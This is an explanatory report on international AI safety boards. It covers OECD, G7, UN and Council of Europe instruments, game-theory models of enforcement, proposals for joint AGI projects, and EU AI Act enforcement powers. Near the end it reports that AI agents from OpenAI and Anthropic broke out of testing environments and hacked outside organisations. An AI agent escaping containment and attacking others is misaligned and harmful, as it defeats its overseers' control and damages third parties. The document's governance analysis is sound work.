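# International AI safety boards and how OECD and allied states coordinate them

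## What an international AI safety board is

An international AI safety board is a standing body of several states that assesses, tests, sets standards for or supervises advanced artificial intelligence. The term covers bodies with many names, including panels, networks, commissions and agencies. A standing body keeps operating between meetings, with staff and a budget, so the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 do not qualify. The series has grown and has hosts lined up through 2028, but as Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, it still relies on informal arrangements, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat.

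An international AI safety board can exist without a treaty. In *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, Maas and Villalobos (2023) include three kinds of international institution: formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization; small secretariats that look after a single treaty; and loose groupings of states, such as the G7. The first thing to read about a formal body is its mandate, the tasks and powers its founding document gives it. A mandate can be limited in time. The UN General Assembly gave its new scientific panel on AI a three-year remit, but the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, has authority to meet only once more. Participants noted this mismatch at a meeting summarised in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

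Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This definition shifts as models improve and is hard to apply. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in 2023 that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model is "frontier". Lawmakers have instead used a proxy, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act singles out models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations; a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. Proposals for international agreements tend to set lower thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggestions ranging from 10^21 to 10^25, a ten-thousandfold difference. Two boards could therefore both claim to supervise "frontier AI" but cover very different numbers of companies.

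### Supranational and intergovernmental bodies

A supranational body can make decisions that bind member states or companies without every state agreeing to each one. In an intergovernmental body, the states keep control, and each has only the obligations it has accepted.

The European Union (EU) is a clear example of a supranational body. Its 27 members agreed by treaty that, in many fields, a large enough majority of their governments, together with the European Parliament, can pass laws that bind every member, including those that voted against them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce some of these laws directly against companies, and it already has this power over some AI companies.

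The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body where 38 governments compare and align their policies. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which have legal force, but according to the OECD, a Decision does not bind a member that abstains when the Council adopts it. The Council seldom adopts Decisions and far more often adopts Recommendations, which express a political commitment but create no legal duty.

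Such Recommendations, like the G7's codes of conduct for AI developers, are soft law, meaning agreed rules that carry no legal obligation. Soft law can still change behaviour, and Maas and Villalobos consider it particularly useful when talks on a stronger regime slow down or fail, because informal standards can fill the gap. Its weakness is that a government can ignore a Recommendation without breaking the law, although doing so may embarrass it.

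In practice, a body can fall between the two types, because it can have one element of supranational authority and lack the rest. These elements include officials who take no instructions from their home governments, decisions that states must obey, and direct dealings with firms or individuals. An AI board might, for instance, employ fully independent inspectors whose findings are not binding on anyone.

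### Why national rules may not be enough

A company in one country can sell access to an AI model all over the world. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. A criminal in a second country can use the model to attack a hospital's computers in a third. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that the French presidency published in November, rests on this reasoning. Its signatories hold that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

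Most countries are in an even weaker position because they have no frontier developer to regulate. When the American company Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview, which may be able to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, it chose the 40 or so technology firms and institutions that would get access. A commentary in UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, objected that no government had given Anthropic a mandate to make that choice and no international body oversaw it. Governments can also shut other countries out. Brookings reports that after Washington put a hold on the release of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, wanted reassurance by July 2026 that they would keep their access to American models.

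Companies can also move an activity to the place with the weakest rules, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. A state that regulates alone may therefore lose the business and still be exposed to the risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* notes that frontier developers are spread around the world, so a British law with no international reach would miss many of them. Governments with large markets have less reason to worry about companies leaving. A developer that wants European customers has to meet European rules wherever it puts its offices, whereas a country with a small market has much less bargaining power.

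Fear of falling behind can also keep governments from acting, even when all of them see the danger. Suppose two states would each rather that both slowed down to test their models than that neither did, but each thinks the worst outcome is to slow down alone, because its rival would take the lead and the danger would remain. Neither wants to go first. A board that checks and reports might be enough if each state would keep its promise as long as it felt sure of the other, because they lack only trustworthy information. But if each would cheat whenever the other held back, information alone will not help, and someone has to penalise cheating.

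Scholefield and colleagues list this competitive pressure among the reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to domestic regulation. They also point to the supply chain for AI hardware, which runs through many countries, so anyone checking whether a state is complying with an agreement will probably need help from others.

A new body may not be necessary. A large state can shape what happens abroad on its own, by controlling exports of the chips needed to train AI or by setting rules that foreign companies adopt to keep its customers (called the "Brussels effect" when the EU does it). Many international lawyers think existing law already covers AI and needs only clarification. Others would give the job to an existing organisation. Maas and Villalobos set out all these routes before turning to new institutions, and warn that people who cite decades-old organisations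 as models often underestimate how much has changed since. States now tend to expand the roles of existing institutions, and the United States tends to favour non-binding agreements over treaties.

The United States also fits the argument poorly, because it hosts so many of the leading developers that it could bind them through domestic law. So far it has mostly chosen not to. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. California and New York have gone further than any other American jurisdiction, but according to Just Security, a law and policy journal, their statutes require developers to disclose what their models can do and give regulators no power to halt deployment.

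*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, concludes that enforceable international agreements are politically untenable for now in both Washington and Beijing. According to the paper, Washington has no incentive to constrain its industry through such agreements when it could regulate at home, and Beijing cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The paper recommends that governments draft treaty texts now so that they can act quickly if a crisis changes the politics. This view may be too pessimistic, but it does identify a limit of institutional design, since even a well-designed board cannot supply the political will that its most important members lack.

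### The forums and their members

The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019 and supplies data, analysis and draft standards to other forums, including the G7 and the G20. The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. Its Hiroshima Process of 2023 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G20 is a wider group of large economies, made up of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It matters here mainly because the United States and China both belong to it. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against the loss of control over AI, but that it needs the support of both countries.

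The 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) can discuss AI in its Global Dialogue, and its scientific panel assesses the evidence without recommending policy. The EU is the standard example of supranational power and has the most extensive AI statute of any of these forums. AI safety institutes, by contrast, are government units that test advanced models and research their risks, whatever their official names. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU have all set up an institute or something similar. The American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

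The OECD, the G7 and the G20 are clubs, open only to states that meet a condition or receive an invitation. When a country wants to join the OECD, for example, committees review whether it is willing and able to carry out the organisation's legal instruments. Clubs often settle policy faster because their members already agree on a lot. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, acknowledges that UN processes are slow but values them because every country has a seat, including those that build no powerful models but will be affected by them.

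The OECD's 38 members include most of Europe, the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Türkiye, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Türkiye's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Türkiye-OECD Relations* that eight more states, including Brazil and Indonesia, are in accession talks. China is one of five non-member "Key Partners", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Key Partners join policy discussions and regular surveys, but the members run the organisation through the Council, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*.

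"Allied states" are governments that work closely with OECD members on AI but do not belong to the OECD. There is no official list of them. Singapore is the clearest example. It has its own AI safety institute, and its officials join those of Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in a regular AI dialogue that Brookings co-hosts. Five EU members (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania) are also outside the OECD, but EU law on AI applies to them. Other states cooperate more loosely by joining particular initiatives. One such initiative is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published in September 2026. Seven of the twenty countries whose leaders or ministers first signed it are not OECD members, including Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

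| State | OECD | G7 | G20 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Member | Member | No |
| South Korea | Member | No | Member | No |
| Romania | In accession talks | No | Only through the EU | Member |
| China | Key Partner | No | Member | No |
| India | Key Partner | No | Member | No |
| Singapore | No | No | No | No |

### What exists now, and what a designer must decide

As of December 2026, no body has worldwide power to approve or stop an AI model. Governments and companies have asked for more. The Finnish-hosted call is for UN members to explore a new institution, and OpenAI wants a coalition under American leadership, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. For now, most existing bodies advise, as the OECD does, report, as the UN panel does, or test models, as the safety institutes do. The American institute tests under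 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, but speakers at the Brookings meeting that month saw more optics than clear commitments in it.

Designing a stronger board, or judging a proposal for one, involves a series of choices, and the early ones narrow the later ones. The first is the board's purpose, because a body that informs governments needs much less than one that restrains them. The second is whether the board may only recommend or may also bind states and companies. The designer can then choose how the board will work. It might produce a shared scientific assessment, test models jointly, set standards and have members review one another as financial regulators do, or certify states and inspect developers. Membership and voting come next,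 since a government will weigh its seat and its vote against what the board could do to it. The designer must then connect the board to other international bodies and to the national regulators who will carry out much of the work, and decide in advance what evidence would count as success or failure.

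## Deciding what the board is for

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals they reviewed into seven functions a board might have. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) start from eight narrower tasks and group them into four imagined institutions. The two classifications largely overlap. They differ mainly in that Ho and colleagues have one organisation both write safety rules and police them, whereas Maas and Villalobos mostly keep these functions separate.

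### Seven functions

Governments are unlikely to act together against a danger that some of them doubt. A scientific assessment body tries to establish what the evidence shows, without telling governments what to do. Its experts would read new studies, redraft chapters and answer governments' comments on drafts, much as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change do. Ho and colleagues call their version a Commission on Frontier AI. Because the science is so unsettled, they doubt that it could reach a consensus if it also aimed at broad political representation.

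Governments that agree on the facts still have to agree on a response. That is work for diplomats, who would trade draft wording, prepare the next ministers' meeting and look for a compromise that everyone can sign. The G7, the G20 and the OECD already do this work. A less obvious model is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which maintains voluntary but internationally recognized food standards. Maas and Villalobos report that a forum with many members may settle for only what every member will accept, and that a club that leaves out China may achieve little.

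A board that coordinates regulation deals with mismatched national rules. A company may have to test the same model differently in every market, and a country with a weak regulator leaves its neighbours exposed. The board's staff might revise testing standards and help governments draft their first AI laws. The International Civil Aviation Organization coordinates regulation of air safety, and the Financial Action Task Force does the same for money laundering.

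States and companies may be tempted to break some rules while hoping that everyone else obeys them, and an enforcement body exists to catch those that cheat. Its inspectors might visit a data centre, compare the chips they find with those the operator declared, and report any gap, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material. Scientists asked for such a body in October 2026, as Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Proposals differ in how far it should go. Ho and colleagues describe a range from self-reporting by states to inspections of large data centres, and expect agreement to become harder as the checks become more intrusive. They would give this work and standard-setting to an Advanced AI Governance Organization.

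An accident or attack involving AI could cross borders before governments knew whom to contact. An emergency-response body would spend most weeks reading incident reports, updating its contact lists and running exercises. Possible models include the World Health Organization, which has a procedure for declaring an international health emergency, and the Financial Stability Board, which watches for weaknesses that could spread through the financial system. Gutierrez, one of the writers whom Maas and Villalobos review, borrows from Interpol, the international police organisation, which circulates "red notices" about wanted people. An AI body could send similar alerts about a dangerous system, and the developer could contest an alert before an arbitration board. However, an alert may come too late if people are already using the system. Ho and colleagues do not include emergency response in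 their list of functions.

Joint research addresses a different problem. Everyone benefits from better safety techniques, so each state is tempted to let others pay for them. In a shared laboratory, researchers from many countries would run experiments on computers that their governments had bought together. The usual model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

The last function is spreading the benefits of advanced AI. Countries that cannot build or afford it have little reason to support rules that mainly protect someone else's lead. What Ho and colleagues call a Frontier AI Collaborative might negotiate a bulk price with a developer, pay for a version of its model in a neglected language, or train local businesses to use it. Gavi, a public-private partnership, does something similar with vaccines. Access alone may not help a country without reliable electricity or trained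 engineers, and criminals may also benefit from a general-purpose model that hospitals find useful.

Sharing can also be part of a bargain. Stafford and Trager, whose work Maas and Villalobos summarise, argue that when one country is far ahead, both sides can gain if the leader shares the technology and the others stop trying to catch up. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". The effect would presumably weaken as the gap closed, because a country that thinks it can win has less reason to accept a share.

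### Building AI together

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for projects that have little in common. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage points out that such a project might replace private development or run alongside it, and that such choices could lead to very different outcomes. For someone designing a board, the most important distinction is between studying safety together and building the most powerful models together.

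Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would do only safety research. It would have its own computers and engineers, and access to companies' models by agreement. Companies may refuse, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights. The project might also draw scarce safety researchers away from AI companies, so Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both. They also note that outsiders can do some testing through ordinary remote access, and that research into a model's inner workings needs the weights but could often use an older, less sensitive model.

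The case for building frontier models together rests mainly on cost. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that the investment needed is too large for any single European government or company. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, which it calls bridge powers. Such a country can rely on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier may degrade or cut off, or it can limit its use of them and fall behind. Partners could share the costs of development, which the memo projects at $6.6 billion for the leading training run in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and about $20 billion for the computers to run it.

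It could also recruit well, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Its weak point is computing power. By the memo's count, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 between them. Abecassis and colleagues answer that the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier while spending less. But their case is mostly about sovereignty and competitiveness. A new frontier developer might be more careful than the existing ones, but any safety agreement would then have to restrain one more competitor.

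Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership with allied states and large technology companies. One model is the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led military aircraft programme in which partners' financial contributions affect how soon they receive the jets. In a pilot, the members would agree on funding, buy the next generation of chips and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would pay for a larger computing cluster, then an even larger one. The remaining private projects would eventually join, because chip makers would sell their best products to the partnership first and perhaps, in time, to nobody else. China would stay outside because of the risk of espionage, but it might receive evidence about training runs, or even send inspectors, under an arms-control agreement.

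Belfield compares this plan with leaving development to private companies or to a single government. Belfield ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the argument for them depends heavily on the allies being able to influence Washington.

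The main objection to the plan is that it concentrates power. Belfield accepts that it could reduce the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but replies that rising costs are already squeezing out everyone except a few giant companies, so the realistic alternative is also concentrated. Belfield also argues that a project with several governments and companies inside it would have to explain its decisions to them, which makes secret abuse harder than in a national project. But Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and the allies to have no formal vote. They could complain or leave, though leaving is a weak threat for a country that has already handed over its money and chips.

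Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the allies more control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so that the United States could not simply take over the project.

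This is a good answer to someone who fears an American government project, because a coalition limits its leading member, but a weaker one to someone who would prefer several regulated companies. Forethought itself lists concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage of the international project compared with regulated companies. Davidson and Hadshar, in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, find it very unclear whether centralising would be good. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also warns that a successful international project could be powerful compared with any single state that had joined it.

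A body that builds frontier AI would also be badly placed to inspect its competitors. Belfield gives the supervising role to a separate International AI Agency. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* urges campaigners to push for an inspection body instead. It cites the ozone treaties, in which governments first reached a political agreement and later strengthened the detailed controls with expert advice.

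### What each function needs from the states

Two small examples show why a board that sets standards can be much weaker than one that enforces restraint. The payoffs are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is State 1's payoff.

In the first example, two states choose between safety tests A and B. If both choose the same test, their companies can test a model once and sell it in both countries. Otherwise, every company pays for two rounds of testing.

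| Invented payoffs | State 2 uses test A | State 2 uses test B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 uses test A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| State 1 uses test B | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once both states use test A, a state that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 3 to 1. Neither has a reason to leave, so the agreement holds without penalties. The states may still argue about which test to adopt. Suppose test A came from State 1 and is worth only 2 to State 2. State 2 would have preferred its own test, but it still does better than the 1 it would get by switching alone. The board has to help the states choose a test, then publish it and keep it up to date.

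Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on dilemmas of this kind, uses standard-setting as an example. Some real cases fit this description. Ho and colleagues report that many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force adopt its standards because they think doing so is in their interest. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, which finds that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

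The example assumes that each state runs the test. If a government could pass its own companies' models without testing them, and other countries still let those models in, it would save money by cheating. The states would then have a problem more like the next one.

In the second example, each state decides whether to hold back its most dangerous AI development or to race.

| Invented payoffs | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
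|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for State 1 either way, and the same is true for State 2, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back does not help because it doesn't change the payoffs.

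A board can change them by making it likely that a cheat will pay a penalty. Call the chance of detection *p* and the penalty *F*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. A state that races while the other holds back now expects 4 − *pF*. Holding back gives it 3. It has no reason to cheat if

3 ≥ 4 − *pF*, which means *pF* ≥ 1.

For the agreement to hold, the chance of detection times the penalty must be at least 1, which is the extra amount a state gains by cheating. With a penalty of 2, the board must catch at least half of all cheating. If it catches only 40%, cheating is worth 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, which is more than the 3 a state gets by complying, and the agreement fails. At 60%, cheating is worth 2.8 and the agreement holds. If the penalty is exactly 1, the board must detect all cheating, and if the penalty is smaller, no amount of inspection is enough.

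An enforcement body needs both access and a credible penalty, and the penalty may be harder to arrange. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting imports of AI from countries the organisation has not certified, or making access to technology and computing resources depend on taking part. Belfield would deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation. Such measures would hurt a country that has to import its chips, but would do much less to the United States, whose companies design the chips and build many of the leading models.

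The other state can also impose the penalty by starting to race again. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause that two states protect in this way. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either state gains from cooperating. This becomes harder over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a state that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond.

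In Gan's example, the weaker country starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months. Cooperation is worthwhile for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause is not worth starting. The figures are illustrative, and Gan leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect one's data centres, which would make agreement harder still. Even so, a designer should not assume that inspections good enough at the start will stay good enough. Enforcement alone also cannot start an agreement, because both countries racing remains a stable outcome in Gan's model.

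*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs. Winning a race is worth less if the winner might lose control of what it has built. In the paper's table, a state gets 5 when both states hold back and only 3 when it races alone. With payoffs like these, a board that only checked and reported might be enough.

Leaders' beliefs partly determine which example describes the real rivalry, so a scientific body could help an enforcement body by changing those beliefs. If new evidence convinced both governments that racing alone was worth 3.5 instead of 4, the gain from cheating would fall to 0.5. With the same penalty of 2, the inspectors would need to catch only a quarter of the cheating.

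### One body or several

The functions can support one another, which is an argument for putting them all in one organisation. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, looked for lessons in the history of trade and environmental agreements. A central body has more influence. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct the problem. Poorer countries and civil society groups also struggle to pay for travel to many different meetings.

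One argument against a single body is that negotiations among many countries are slow. Countries took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%; the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, all its work may fail with it. An ineffective body that survives can be just as harmful, because it takes the place a better one might have filled.

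Cihon and colleagues also point out that international bodies tend to have either many members or strict rules, but not both. A scientific panel needs wide membership if countries are to trust its findings. An enforcement body mainly needs the states that could build dangerous systems to join and accept inspections. A board that does both jobs under one set of membership rules risks doing one of them badly.

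Having several bodies does not guarantee that they divide the work sensibly either. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a 2025 study that coded more than a hundred institutions involved in governing AI and found that they differed little in function. The present system therefore has many of the drawbacks of fragmentation without its main benefit, specialisation. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a later book by Maas, adds that no arrangement of institutions can be separated from the distribution of power among its participants.

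The best way to divide the jobs probably depends on which ones help each other. Setting standards fits well with helping governments apply them, because the staff learn which rules are impractical. Sharing benefits fits with enforcement if the body can withhold those benefits from a state that cheats. Ho and colleagues see scientific assessment and safety research as an obvious pair. Assessment fits less well with enforcement, because governments would have more reason to dispute a scientific finding that could lead directly to a penalty. Companies might also tell researchers less if the same organisation could punish them for what they revealed.

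This favours a small group of linked bodies over either a single agency or the many separate bodies that exist now. If governments prefer one organisation, they can limit the damage from a poor design. Cihon and colleagues point to founding agreements that expire unless members renew them, that require regular renegotiation, or that let an organisation add new parts later. A board could start with a shared safety test, which needs no penalties, and take on inspections only when its members were ready to accept them.

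## Choosing how much legal power the board has

A board needs little legal power to run a shared safety test, but a great deal to demand access to a model or keep one off the market. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), divide the legal force of an international arrangement into obligation (whether the rule binds), precision (how exactly it describes the required conduct) and delegation (whether the parties have given a third party the power to interpret and enforce it). An arrangement can be strong in one respect and weak in the others. For example, a treaty can be binding but so vague that nobody can clearly break it, while a voluntary code can be exact.

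Four existing AI instruments form a rough scale.

| Instrument | Who takes on duties | Legal force | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Governments that adhere | Political commitment | Awkward questions from other governments |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Companies that volunteer | None | Bad publicity |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify | Binding treaty | Talks between the parties |
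| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that supply the EU market | Binding law | Fines, or loss of the market |

### Recommendations to governments

The OECD adopted its AI Principles as a Recommendation in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. By then, 47 parties adhered to them, including the EU and non-members such as Argentina and Brazil. The Recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for governments on how to encourage it. Under the principle closest to the work of a safety board, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives. The 2024 revision added that there should be ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

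The OECD AI Principles set no test, capability threshold or deadline. If a government let a company release a model that nobody could shut down, other members could raise this in an OECD committee. The government could reply that its existing law was adequate, and no one has the authority to rule that it is wrong. The Principles have wide support partly because they are so vague. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

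The Global Partnership on AI tried to turn the Principles into practical projects. Canada and France led its launch in 2020, the OECD hosted its secretariat, and expert groups worked on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's own AI work under the existing name. The combined partnership had 44 members, and non-OECD countries such as India take part on equal terms. The merger was easy partly because there was no treaty to amend. Governments had one fewer organisation to attend, but the new partnership has no more power over states or companies than the old one had.

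### A code that companies report on

The G7's Hiroshima code lists eleven actions for developers, including testing for risks before and after release, publishing a system's capabilities and limitations, and protecting it against theft. Because the code is voluntary, outsiders at first had no regular way to check whether a company that publicly supported it was following it.

The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025 to fill this gap. Companies answer a questionnaire in seven parts:

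- how they identify and evaluate risks
- how they manage those risks and secure their systems
- what they publish about their advanced models
- how they govern themselves and handle incidents
- how they help people recognise AI-generated content
- what safety research they fund
- how they contribute to wider human interests

They answer largely in their own words. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

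Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had reported when the OECD analysed the first round of reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). Large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Many organisations tested their models by attacking them, and some used AI tools to help. Few organisations outside the largest companies had adopted watermarks or similar ways to mark AI-generated content.

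These findings come from companies that volunteered to report on themselves. Companies with poor practices could choose not to take part, so the reports probably show better practices than are typical among developers. Free-text answers are hard to compare, since two companies can both describe "extensive testing" and mean very different amounts of work. The code sets no penalty for companies that break it or stop reporting. A false answer might still expose a company to legal action under ordinary consumer-protection law, which is one reason to require companies to make their claims in writing.

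### A treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 and is, as Scholefield and colleagues note, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States outside Europe can join, and the first signatories included the United States and Israel as well as the United Kingdom and the EU. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

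Each party to the convention must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also have AI systems assessed for risks, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether to ban some uses. A party may apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". A government that already relies on voluntary codes can therefore argue that it complies.

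Other exemptions exclude much of what a safety board would want to supervise. The convention does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to work that protects their national security, although that work must still comply with international law. The convention also leaves out research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, an exception that could matter if a frontier model escapes from a test.

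The convention's parties report to a conference of their own representatives and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The conference has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. No state had ratified it by mid-2025; the Council of Europe's treaty office publishes the current count.

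### Binding law in the European Union

The EU AI Act applies directly to companies, including foreign ones that supply the European market. Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

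Two bodies with similar names help run the system. The AI Office is part of the Commission and, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Board is a committee of national governments. Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, each member state sends one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. The Office attends without a vote, acts as the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda.

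The Board has only an advisory role. The Office must consult it before evaluating an AI model, but the Board has no veto, so a government cannot use its vote there to block an investigation of its national champion. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board held its tenth meeting in November 2026 and endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years. The Office is therefore the better model for a powerful international board, while the Board is an example of how to keep governments informed.

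#### From a question to a recall

The Office usually starts with technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The first formal step is a request for documents or information. If the Office still cannot tell whether the company is complying, it can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of 60 independent experts.

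The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions source code as something an evaluation can cover. Its later procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let the Commission ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluators. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation, and the Commission must consider any contract they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months.

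Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers suitable commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent and involve a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that on first examination points to an infringement. This is the closest any existing international arrangement comes to an emergency stop for a frontier model, although it works only within the EU.

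The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for breaking the substantive rules as for withholding information or refusing access. If the maximum for obstruction were lower, a company that had broken the rules might choose to hide the evidence and pay the smaller fine.

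Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A board with similar powers would need its own court or tribunal, which its members would also have to agree to set up.

#### Dates and first cases

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. A July 2026 amendment postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content took effect on 2 December 2026.

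The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent them to more than 30 companies and asked providers of the most advanced models extra questions. In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations.

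Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings might open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not yet fined a developer under these rules.

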